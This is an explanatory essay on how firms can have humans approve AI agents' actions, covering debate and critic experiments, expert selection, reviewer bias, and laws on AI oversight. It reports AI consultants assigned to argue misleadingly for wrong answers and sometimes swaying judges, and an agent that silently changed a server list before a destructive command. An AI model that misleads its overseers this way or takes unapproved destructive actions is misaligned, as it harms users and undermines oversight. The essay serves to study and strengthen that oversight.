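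As with the specialist reviewer, though, how much harm the errors do matters more for an approval step than accuracy. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are bad, and unaided approvers catch 40% of those and wrongly refuse 10% of the good ones. With an assistant, they wrongly refuse only 2% of the good actions, but they catch only 30% of the bad ones because they approve the bad actions that the assistant recommends.

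| | Accuracy | Bad actions caught | Cost of errors per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 99.0% | 0% | $100 |
| Approvers alone | 89.5% | 40% | $65 |
| Approvers with the assistant | 97.3% | 30% | $71 |

As in the earlier example, each bad action that gets through costs $10,000 and each good one refused costs $50. These figures exclude the approver's time. Approving everything is the most accurate policy but also the most expensive. Using the assistant raises accuracy by almost eight points but costs the firm about $6 more per request, because people catch fewer bad actions with its help.

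A firm can find this out by giving the same seeded test to two randomly chosen groups of approvers, one with the assistant and one without. It should also run the assistant alone on the same actions, and compare all three results with approving everything. The seeds need to include bad actions that the assistant recommends approving, since an approver who catches only what the assistant flags adds nothing to it. There should be enough of these to report separately. If the assistant misses one bad action in ten, a test with 30 randomly chosen seeds will contain only about three that it misses, so the firm will have to collect the assistant's known mistakes and add them to the test.

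## Giving non-experts opposing arguments or critiques

In an ordinary approval request, the approver hears only one side: the agent proposes an action and, if asked, explains why it is right. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a person, chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. Experiments usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask it questions.

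An opponent might help because checking one step takes less knowledge than checking a whole answer. The office manager can't tell whether the command that removes duplicate customers is correct. But if a second AI objects that the command will delete Mrs. Lopez, who has no email address and no duplicate, the manager can look her up. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so an equally capable opponent will usually find the weak step in a wrong answer. But an opponent can also raise a plausible objection to a good action, and a judge who can't check the objection won't know which confident expert to believe.

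### Two sessions on one programming question

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how researchers at New York University tried the method on people who could not program. One question showed a short function that splits a text into sentences and counts how many begin with the word "I." Judges had to decide whether it returns 0 or 1 for the text "Hello world." The answer is 0, because the only sentence begins with "Hello."

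In a consultancy session, the AI had to argue that the answer was 1. The judge repeatedly asked for a justification, and the AI replied that "Hello world" met the condition through an "abstract logic" in the function. The judge got no solid evidence and decided against the AI's answer. In a debate apparently about the same question, one AI was supposed to argue for 0 and the other for 1. The AI assigned 1 argued for 0 instead in its second and third turns, and the judge took this as a clear sign that 0 was right.

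Both judges chose correctly, but they explained their choices by how the AIs had behaved rather than by what the code does. Another judge leaned toward believing a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question, which a consistent liar would also do.

The researchers ran two pilots with five judges. Each pilot had 10 debates and 10 consultancies. Judges were right in 8 debates in both pilots, and in all 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 in the second. The samples are tiny, but the high consultancy scores were a problem because the researchers wanted to know whether debate protects people from an AI that can fool them, and these AIs could not fool the judges.

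On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely for wrong answers, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to mislead or switched sides. On harder questions, the AI arguing for the right answer also made too many mistakes. The researchers gave the dishonest AI a doctored record of the program's steps, but this made little difference. They dropped the project in that form but did not count its failure as evidence against debate.

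The judges also had a search engine but hardly used it. Some searched for the name of a variable, which is just a label the programmer made up. An approver unfamiliar with a field often doesn't know what to look up. One reader of the postmortem suggested that judges ask both AIs what to search for.

### When the debaters can read something the judge cannot

Earlier experiments tested a different gap, in which the debaters had a whole short story and the judge saw only the snippets they quoted. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both took their stories from QuALITY, the reading test used in Bowman's sandwiching experiment. Debate beat consultancy in both. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people without access to the story reached up to 88% accuracy in the second experiment.

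These judges could have understood the story if they had been able to read it, so an honest debater only had to quote the sentence that settled the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence and not from better checking. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges without a hidden text in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

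The hidden-text results are therefore most relevant to approvers who lack information. Alexey Grigorev understood what `terraform destroy` does but had not noticed that the agent had replaced the list of servers the command would delete. An opponent that had read the record could have told him in one sentence. The office manager can already see the whole command but does not know how to interpret it, so quoting it would not help.

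### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half skeptical of those views. Each person judged whether claims were true or false before and after three rounds with either one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate). The copies cited sources and answered questions. The study included 448 sessions of each type, and a session took about 11 minutes.

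| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate's final advantage was 10 points overall and 15 points among people with mainstream views. The five-point difference among skeptics could be due to chance.

The consultancy sessions also show that people can become less accurate when only the agent makes a case for its action. In the 230 sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, people had the right answer 61% of the time before it said anything. Afterward they had it only 37% of the time, which is the catch rate. When the consultant was right, people rejected its answer 16% of the time. Both rates are close to those in Recchia's first study.

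One judge began 75% confident in the true claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant argued that the claim was false. The judge asked the right question, whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The consultant agreed that they recirculate air but said that poor ventilation was the main concern. The judge ended 100% confident that the claim was false. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that the consultant had not answered the question.

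However, the consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and Elasky and colleagues note that assigning positions this way can make consultancy artificially weak. Most agents are right far more often, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary approval step.

### Topics outside the judge's expertise

The largest of these tests with people is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It covers 507 judges in five experiments, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words.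 Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then lost interest. The first debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976. The second replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Readers who have heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but others must decide which debater to believe.

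| What people did | Right before | Right after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Read a debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 → 68 |

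Debate helped people choose the right statement, although arguments for both sides had made little difference in Recchia's first study. Of the 92 people in the debate group (first row), 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four did the reverse. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet their confidence rose more than the debate group's.

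But 57.6% accuracy is a weak basis for approving an action, because guessing between two statements gives 50%. With 92 people, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of the gain could have come from people guessing again. If an approver were right 57.6% of the time about both good and bad actions, then out of 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, they would stop about six bad actions and let four through, while refusing about 420 good ones.

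Mistaken beliefs about the topic were hard to overcome. Among people who started with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of their answers were still wrong. An approver who wrongly believes that deleted records go to a recycle bin might likewise approve a deletion even after reading a good argument against it.

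Confidence predicted accuracy better here than in some of the medical experiments. When Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from several of the debate experiments, 61% were right. When people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% of their judgments were right, but only 28% of all judgments met that threshold. A firm that let these people decide only when they were that confident would have to send most requests elsewhere, and a quarter of the remaining decisions would still be wrong.

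The votes gave the best results. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had already judged the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers, rather than running a separate experiment. The 95% interval for the weighted vote is about 54% to 75%. Discussing the debate with each other made people more confident but did not change their accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. A firm that asks several non-experts should therefore collect their answers before they talk to each other.

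### A critic that can agree

The debaters in these experiments had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Elasky and colleagues tested a format closer to an approval step, in which one AI model, the proposer, writes its own answer to a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether to agree and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

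The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all of which software can score. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often correct judges had worked something out for themselves instead of summarizing what the others had said.

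| Critic and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No clear change | 82% | 31% |
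| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | No clear change | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a claim to verify. Both conditions were missing in the last two pairs, so the study can't separate their effects. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points.

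*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, describes two cases that show the difference. In the first, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned that a tree of three points needs a total of at least 5, so the program should reject a total of 3 but wouldn't. The judge checked this and rejected the program.

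In the second case, a program gave the wrong result when the input was 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and rejected the correct objection with high confidence.

The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. For an approver with limited time, one short critique is therefore a better starting point than several rounds of argument.

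These results call for caution, partly because the judges were AI models and there were only five pairs. An earlier test by Elasky and Nakasako, with smaller models, found no meaningful gain from debate. They and Goyal later added mathematics problems and rewrote the post, reporting gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. In the rewrite, the judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic. If so, the checks that judges write down are poor evidence that they would catch a bad critique.

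A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments said this format sounded more like a grader with extra help than like adversarial debate. Nobody had to defend a lie, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that is trying to deceive its approver. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped human judges find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

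### Using a critic on an agent's action

In the experiments with human judges, people chose between two fixed answers, one of which was right. Approving an agent's action rarely involves such a choice. Instead of the command that removes duplicates, the office manager's agent could propose a narrower command, copy the records first or ask a question, and several of these might be fine. To hold a debate, someone would have to turn the request into a question with two opposing answers, such as "Will this command delete anyone who is not a duplicate?" Writing that question requires some of the knowledge that the approver lacks.

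A critic avoids this problem because it only has to look for faults in the action, but it must be allowed to report that it found none. If 1% of actions are bad and the critic has to object to every action, the approver will read 99 objections to good actions for each objection to a bad one, and will probably learn to ignore the objections.

Each objection should state a consequence and point to a record the approver can check, as the manager can by looking up Mrs. Lopez. The head of sales in the earlier migration example could not check an objection that the orders table has no index, so the system should send that objection to the database engineer. The critic also needs to see the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, because an action can look harmless by itself, for example sending `report.csv` to the auditor. Elasky and colleagues plan to test critics on long records of coding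 agents' work, where the fault may not be visible in any single step.

A critic from the same model family as the agent may miss the same errors the agent does. The approver still has to judge whether the action is what the user wanted.

It is possible to calculate what the approver adds. Suppose only requests with an objection reach the approver. Let k be the share of bad actions to which the critic raises a valid objection, and g the share of good actions to which it objects. Let v be the chance that the approver upholds a valid objection, and u the chance that they uphold an invalid one. Then

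catch rate = k·v

false-rejection rate = g·u

An approver who upholds every objection adds nothing to the critic. Suppose the critic objects to 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, and the approver upholds 90% of the valid objections and 30% of the invalid ones. Together they block 72% of bad actions and 3% of good ones.

Having the approver check the critic's objections can be better or worse than blocking every action the critic objects to, depending on how much harm a bad action does. Assume, as before, that 1% of actions are bad and that each good action refused loses $50. If a bad action does $1,000 of harm, having the approver check the objections saves about $2.70 per request, before counting their time. If it does $10,000 of harm, the check loses the firm about $4.50 per request, because the valid objections the approver dismisses cost more than the wrong refusals they prevent.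 For actions that could do great harm, a non-expert should therefore not be able to overrule the critic on their own. The system should block the action or pass it to a specialist.

A firm can estimate v and u with a seeded test that pairs some bad actions with valid objections and some good actions with false but plausible objections. If approvers also see requests that the critic doesn't object to, the test should include bad actions that the critic endorses, as with an AI assistant.

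## Choosing a specialist and meeting the legal rules on who may approve

A firm that decides to send some requests to a specialist still has to pick one, and the person who picks may know nothing about the field. Suppose the owner of the office manager's firm asks two database consultants about the command that removes duplicate customers, and one would approve it while the other would refuse. The owner can't read the command, so can't tell which consultant is right.

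The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/expert problem. Specialists can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but a novice has no answers to compare (Goldman, 2001, *Experts*). Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence a novice can use, and a firm can turn each into a check.

| Evidence | Check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Have the candidates answer each other's objections in writing, and note which objections go unanswered | A skilled debater can seem better informed |
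| Agreement from other experts | Ask more specialists separately, and ask each what they examined | They may all rely on the same source |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | Confirm that a license or certificate is current and covers this kind of action | A credential is evidence of past training, not of present performance |
| Interests and biases | Ask who pays the candidate and what they gain or lose by each answer | A bias that a whole field shares is hard for outsiders to notice |
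| Track record | Compare the candidate's earlier answers with what happened | Good records are rare |

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which a novice can't assess, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. For the owner, "The database treats all missing email addresses as one group" is esoteric, but "Mrs. Lopez will disappear from the list" is exoteric, because the owner can have someone run the command on a copy and look for her. When the whole argument is esoteric, the owner can still notice that one consultant answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, since well-coached witnesses give them too. In the debate experiments, non-experts who read both sides still often chose the wrong one, which is another reason for caution.

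### Second opinions that add nothing

The owner might ask a third consultant and go with the majority. Goldman uses probability theory to show that this can fail. Let X and Y be two consultants who both approve the command. Their approvals multiply the odds that the command is safe by

[P(X approves | safe) / P(X approves | unsafe)] × [P(Y approves | X approves, safe) / P(Y approves | X approves, unsafe)]

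where the vertical bar means "given that." The left-hand fraction is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and Y's opinion is worth nothing extra. Y doesn't have to be a blind follower for this to happen. Someone who goes along with X 40% of the time, regardless of the truth, adds nothing either.

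Suppose X approves 90% of safe commands and 30% of unsafe ones, and the owner initially thinks a command is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. X's approval triples the odds that the command is safe, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, Y's approval raises the probability to 90%. If Y approves whatever X approves, the probability stays at 75%. If Y approves 90% of the safe commands that X approved and 60% of the unsafe ones, Y's approval raises the probability to about 82%.

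A second specialist's agreement can add evidence even if they have heard the first specialist's reasons. Goldman gives the example of an expert who studies a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague never considered, and agrees only after answering them. A firm should therefore ask a second specialist what they checked as well as what they concluded. Two consultants who put the question to the same AI model may both repeat its mistake. By the same reasoning, a few specialists who work independently can outweigh a larger number who follow one authority.

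### Credentials, track records and seeded tests

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement among experts, because the people who award it confirm that the holder has mastered what they consider basic. Credentials are easy to check and rule out people with no training, but they are only as reliable as the knowledge of the people who award them. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials matter a lot but the expertise behind them is, in Dawes's view, scientifically doubtful. A credential can also cover the wrong subject, as medical degrees did for the doctors who had to treat an invented disease.

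According to Goldman, an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can judge some past answers even if they can't judge the current one, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) later. In 2000, only someone with training in astronomy could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Similarly, the owner can't tell in advance whether a repair will fix the database, but can see afterward whether it works.

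An approver's past decisions are weak evidence of competence, though. If 1% of actions are bad, an administrator who has answered 500 requests has seen only about five bad ones. Refused actions never run, so often nobody learns whether the refusal was correct.

A seeded test supplies the missing cases, but the owner doesn't know enough to write one. The firm could instead use old incidents, whose outcomes are now clear even to non-specialists. It could show each candidate a request that led to a known failure, exactly as it looked beforehand, mixed with similar requests that turned out well, and ask which they would refuse and why. Famous incidents are unsuitable because candidates may recognize them, and a small firm may have to borrow incidents from its suppliers.

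I would expect most firms to need all three methods at different times.

 

Credentials are good enough for drawing up a shortlist. The firm can then use old incidents to choose from it and hidden seeds to check the chosen person's work. Once a firm has one specialist who has done well, that person can write further tests and help assess other candidates. Goldman similarly says that experts' proven success is some reason to trust the people they train or recommend, although some experts are better at training than others.

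*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, questions whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgments when experts conflict, and whether the problem is worth trying to solve. But a firm, unlike a juror facing two expert witnesses, can refuse the action until both consultants have run the command on a copy and looked at the result.

### Specialists who favor their own field

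The person who knows most about an action may also have a stake in it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A firm could exclude anyone with ties to the matter, but it would then lose some of the people who understand it best.

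Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, measured both effects using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of active scientists score applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so they would have more close reviewers and win more grants even if every reviewer were impartial. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

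Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in application quality. But the close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Li judged quality by later publications and citations, which existed even for rejected applications because many applicants had nearly finished the research and published it anyway. If the committees had treated close applicants like any others, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

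Those figures come from a draft. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a loss of around 3% for the published version. In that version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias, so there is a case for keeping close reviewers, but not an overwhelming one.

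Li's committee model helps explain how a biased specialist can still be the better choice. Let Q be the value of a project, U the value of rejecting it, and B the reviewer's personal benefit if it goes ahead. The reviewer recommends the project if the expected value of Q, given what they know, is greater than U − B.

Suppose an agent's proposed actions are worth anything from −$6,000 to $4,000 to a firm, with every value equally likely, and refusing an action is worth nothing. An approver who can't tell the actions apart should refuse them all, because the average action loses $1,000. An unbiased specialist who knows each action's exact value gains the firm an average of $800 per request. If the specialist personally benefits by $1,000 from each approval, they also approve actions that lose the firm up to $1,000, and the firm's average gain falls to $750. It falls to $600 if the benefit is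 $2,000, and to zero if the benefit is $4,000. A small bias costs the firm little because the specialist still refuses the worst actions.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found a bias in the opposite direction. In a grant competition held by a US medical school, they randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to an evaluator's work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

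The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. If only the closest evaluators had judged, the proposals would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking on average. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists scored lower because they notice more of a proposal's faults, while its merits are easier for everyone to see. The pattern did not fit self-interest. Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, though they may have been less promising.

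The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Boudreau and colleagues say Li's result is hard to attribute to closeness of subject alone, because the NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and discussed it in a group. Reviewers may favor people and topics they know but judge the work more strictly when the names are hidden, though neither study tested this directly.

A firm should still exclude approvers with a direct stake, such as the engineer who built the agent or the manager whose deadline depends on the action. It could also hide which colleague made the request, unless the approver needs to know. But it probably shouldn't exclude everyone who works closely with the system, because they know most about how it fails.

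The firm also has to find out whether a close specialist is more discerning or just stricter. Suppose a specialist refuses 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, and a generalist refuses 40% and 2%. With the figures from the earlier cost example, errors cost about $25 per request with the specialist and $61 with the generalist. If a bad action did $500 of harm instead of $10,000, errors would cost about $6 with the specialist and $4 with the generalist. The test should include some good actions that look unfamiliar, because the specialist may refuse whatever is new.

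### The EU AI Act on human overseers

Some laws now specify who may oversee or approve an AI system's decisions. The European Union's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that tidies up a customer database probably would not be high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be.

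The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

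For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as images of their faces, Article 14(5) also requires at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" to confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks can catch more false matches. If each of two officers would confirm 20% of false matches, both will confirm only 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when the second officer copies the first.

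The Act does not specify what kind of competence is "necessary" or how much. Most of the abilities listed in Article 14 concern the AI system rather than the field where it is used. A personnel clerk might know well how a hiring tool tends to fail and still be unable to tell a strong engineering application from a weak one. A regulator could reasonably read "competence" as including knowledge of the field, but a firm can't be sure of that from the text.

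Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but much of what causes the bias, such as how the deployer organizes and motivates its staff, is outside the provider's control.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to standalone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI in products from August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which is different from competence in the field.

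### State laws on denying medical care

Several US states have written more specific rules for health insurers. Before paying for a treatment, an insurer may check whether it is medically necessary, and many now use AI to do this. These laws require a qualified person to approve a denial of care. Colorado, for example, lets insurers use AI to speed up approvals. Applying the stricter rule to denials makes sense if wrongly denying a treatment usually does more harm than wrongly paying for one.

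| State | Who must decide on a denial | In force | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | A licensed professional "competent to evaluate specific clinical issues" | January 1, 2025 | Who determines that the reviewer is competent, and from what evidence |
| Colorado (HB26-1139) | A regulated professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" | Due January 1, 2027 | The same, and how closely the reviewer's specialty must match the case |
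| Washington (SB 5395) | A licensed professional "working within their scope of practice" | June 11, 2026 | Whether a reviewer needs any experience with the treatment |

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) states that existing law already used the same test of competence. The act applied that test to insurers' use of AI, and a California State Assembly analysis explains that it covers delays and changes to care as well as denials.

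The test is stricter than requiring a medical license, since a skin specialist may not be competent to judge a request for heart surgery. But it does not settle harder cases, such as whether a general cancer doctor is competent to judge a treatment for a rare blood cancer. The insurer, which saves money on each denial, will usually decide whether the doctor is competent.

The Colorado General Assembly's act *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) also requires someone to review the terms of the insurance plan. This review is separate from deciding whether the patient needs the treatment, and a doctor may not be the best person to do it. Insurers must tell state agencies about their human oversight process, including the reviewers' qualifications.

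Washington relies more on disclosure to patients and their doctors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires a notice of denial to give the reviewer's "credentials, board certifications, and areas of specialty." A heart surgeon who learns that a skin specialist denied the request has a good argument for an appeal. However, the disclosure helps only if someone objects after the denial.

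An earlier version of the bill went further, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*. It would have entitled the treating doctor to discuss a denial with a reviewer who had experience of the "same or similar service," and the notice would have included the reviewing doctor's national identification number. The enacted notice provision requires the reviewer's specialty but not that number. In Goldman's terms, patients receive evidence of the reviewer's credentials but little to help them check the reviewer's track record.

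### Checking that a qualified reviewer has reviewed

A qualified reviewer can still approve a denial without reading the file. Neither Colorado's act nor Washington's rule on who may deny care sets a minimum time for a review. Washington does limit how long an insurer may take over an electronic request, normally to three days, or one day if it is urgent. A reviewer who had to decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, including time to read the patient's history.

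Insurers could easily record how long reviewers keep each case open. A few seconds would be strong evidence that the reviewer hadn't read it. A longer time is weaker evidence that they had, because they may be slow, distracted or looking at the wrong page.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organization meets rules like those in the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and a warning about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and correctly override them.

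Checklists are much cheaper, but an organization can pass one without its overseers catching any errors. The doctors in the Pakistan trial, for example, would have passed the item on training because they had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but wrong recommendations still made their diagnoses less accurate.

Testing takes time and people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat a test, for example after an AI update or a change of staff. For some requirements, such as fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar difficulty in proving that automation bias affected a decision. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

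They suggest combining the two methods, with tests where a checklist does not give a clear enough result. Checklists could sensibly cover facts that an auditor can look up, such as whether the reviewer has a license and whether the software obeys a refusal. The reviewer's competence and attention need a test, at least where a wrong decision could do serious harm.

An insurer could build such a test from old denials that were overturned on appeal, after independent specialists confirm that the care was necessary. It would mix these with denials that the same specialists consider correct, and make sure that no current patient's care depended on the answers. The overturned denials would be an imperfect sample because many patients never appeal, but the test would measure how often the human reviewer stops a wrong denial. The Colorado and Washington provisions on AI do not require insurers to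 measure this, although both require them to review the AI's performance periodically.

### A disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

Companies also make their own rules about who may approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026, some customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's website and shopping app. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes what the *Financial Times* then reported from internal emails and briefing notes. Amazon had called a meeting about a "trend of incidents," some involving AI-assisted changes. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that new safeguards would include requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

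Amazon disputed much of this. It told Rogelberg that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Both accounts could be partly right if Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon did not adopt it, but the published statements do not show whether that happened.

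The case therefore doesn't show that such a rule works, or even that Amazon tried it. The reported rule would also have substituted seniority for competence in the affected system. A senior engineer who has spent ten years on search may know less about the checkout software than a junior engineer who works on it every day. A better rule would require approval from an experienced engineer who knows the affected system, but fewer people would qualify.

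## Routing requests when specialists are few

When a firm sets a stricter test of competence for approvers, fewer people pass it and each of them receives more requests. A firm with a strict test therefore needs approval routing, meaning rules for which person or automatic check receives each request.

### Common problems at the bottom, rare ones at the top

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which it takes effort to learn and to find the person who knows an answer. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who have learned about rarer problems and can pass the rarest ones further up. Only a few people then need rare knowledge, and they don't spend time on problems the workers can solve.

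A simplified version gives the number of people one specialist can support. Let N be the number of requests a generalist receives in a day, s the share they can settle, and M the number a specialist can review in a day. The specialist can support

M / (N·(1 − s))

generalists. If each generalist receives 20 requests and settles 95% of them, they pass up one a day, so a specialist who reviews 25 a day supports 25 generalists. Now suppose agents raise each generalist's load to 200 requests. At the same 95%, each passes up ten, and the specialist can support only two or three people. To support 25 again, the generalists would have to settle 99.5% of requests themselves.

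Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that dividing work between levels raises the output of US lawyers by at least 30%. They fitted a related model to data on lawyers' earnings and offices, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

In Garicano's model, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help, but an office manager who can't read a database command may see nothing wrong and press Approve. A firm therefore can't rely on approvers to escalate the requests they don't understand. Garicano's levels are also most useful when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them, but software can often recognize a payment or a database change and send it straight to a specialist.

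In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) extended the model to AI that makes confident mistakes, which workers can detect only within their own expertise. In all four arrangements they studied, the number of workers per specialist first falls as AI improves, and rises only later. When AI takes over the workers' tasks, for example, the firm soon needs fewer workers but about as many specialists. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to cut specialists as soon as a firm adopts agents.

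### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to settle itself and which to pass to a person. Applied to approvals, it works in four steps:

1. Estimate the chance that the action is bad, the harm it would do if so, and the loss from refusing it if it is good.
2. Estimate the expected loss from errors under automatic acceptance, review by a generalist, and review by each specialist.
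3. Add the cost of the review and of waiting for it.
4. Choose the option with the lowest total.

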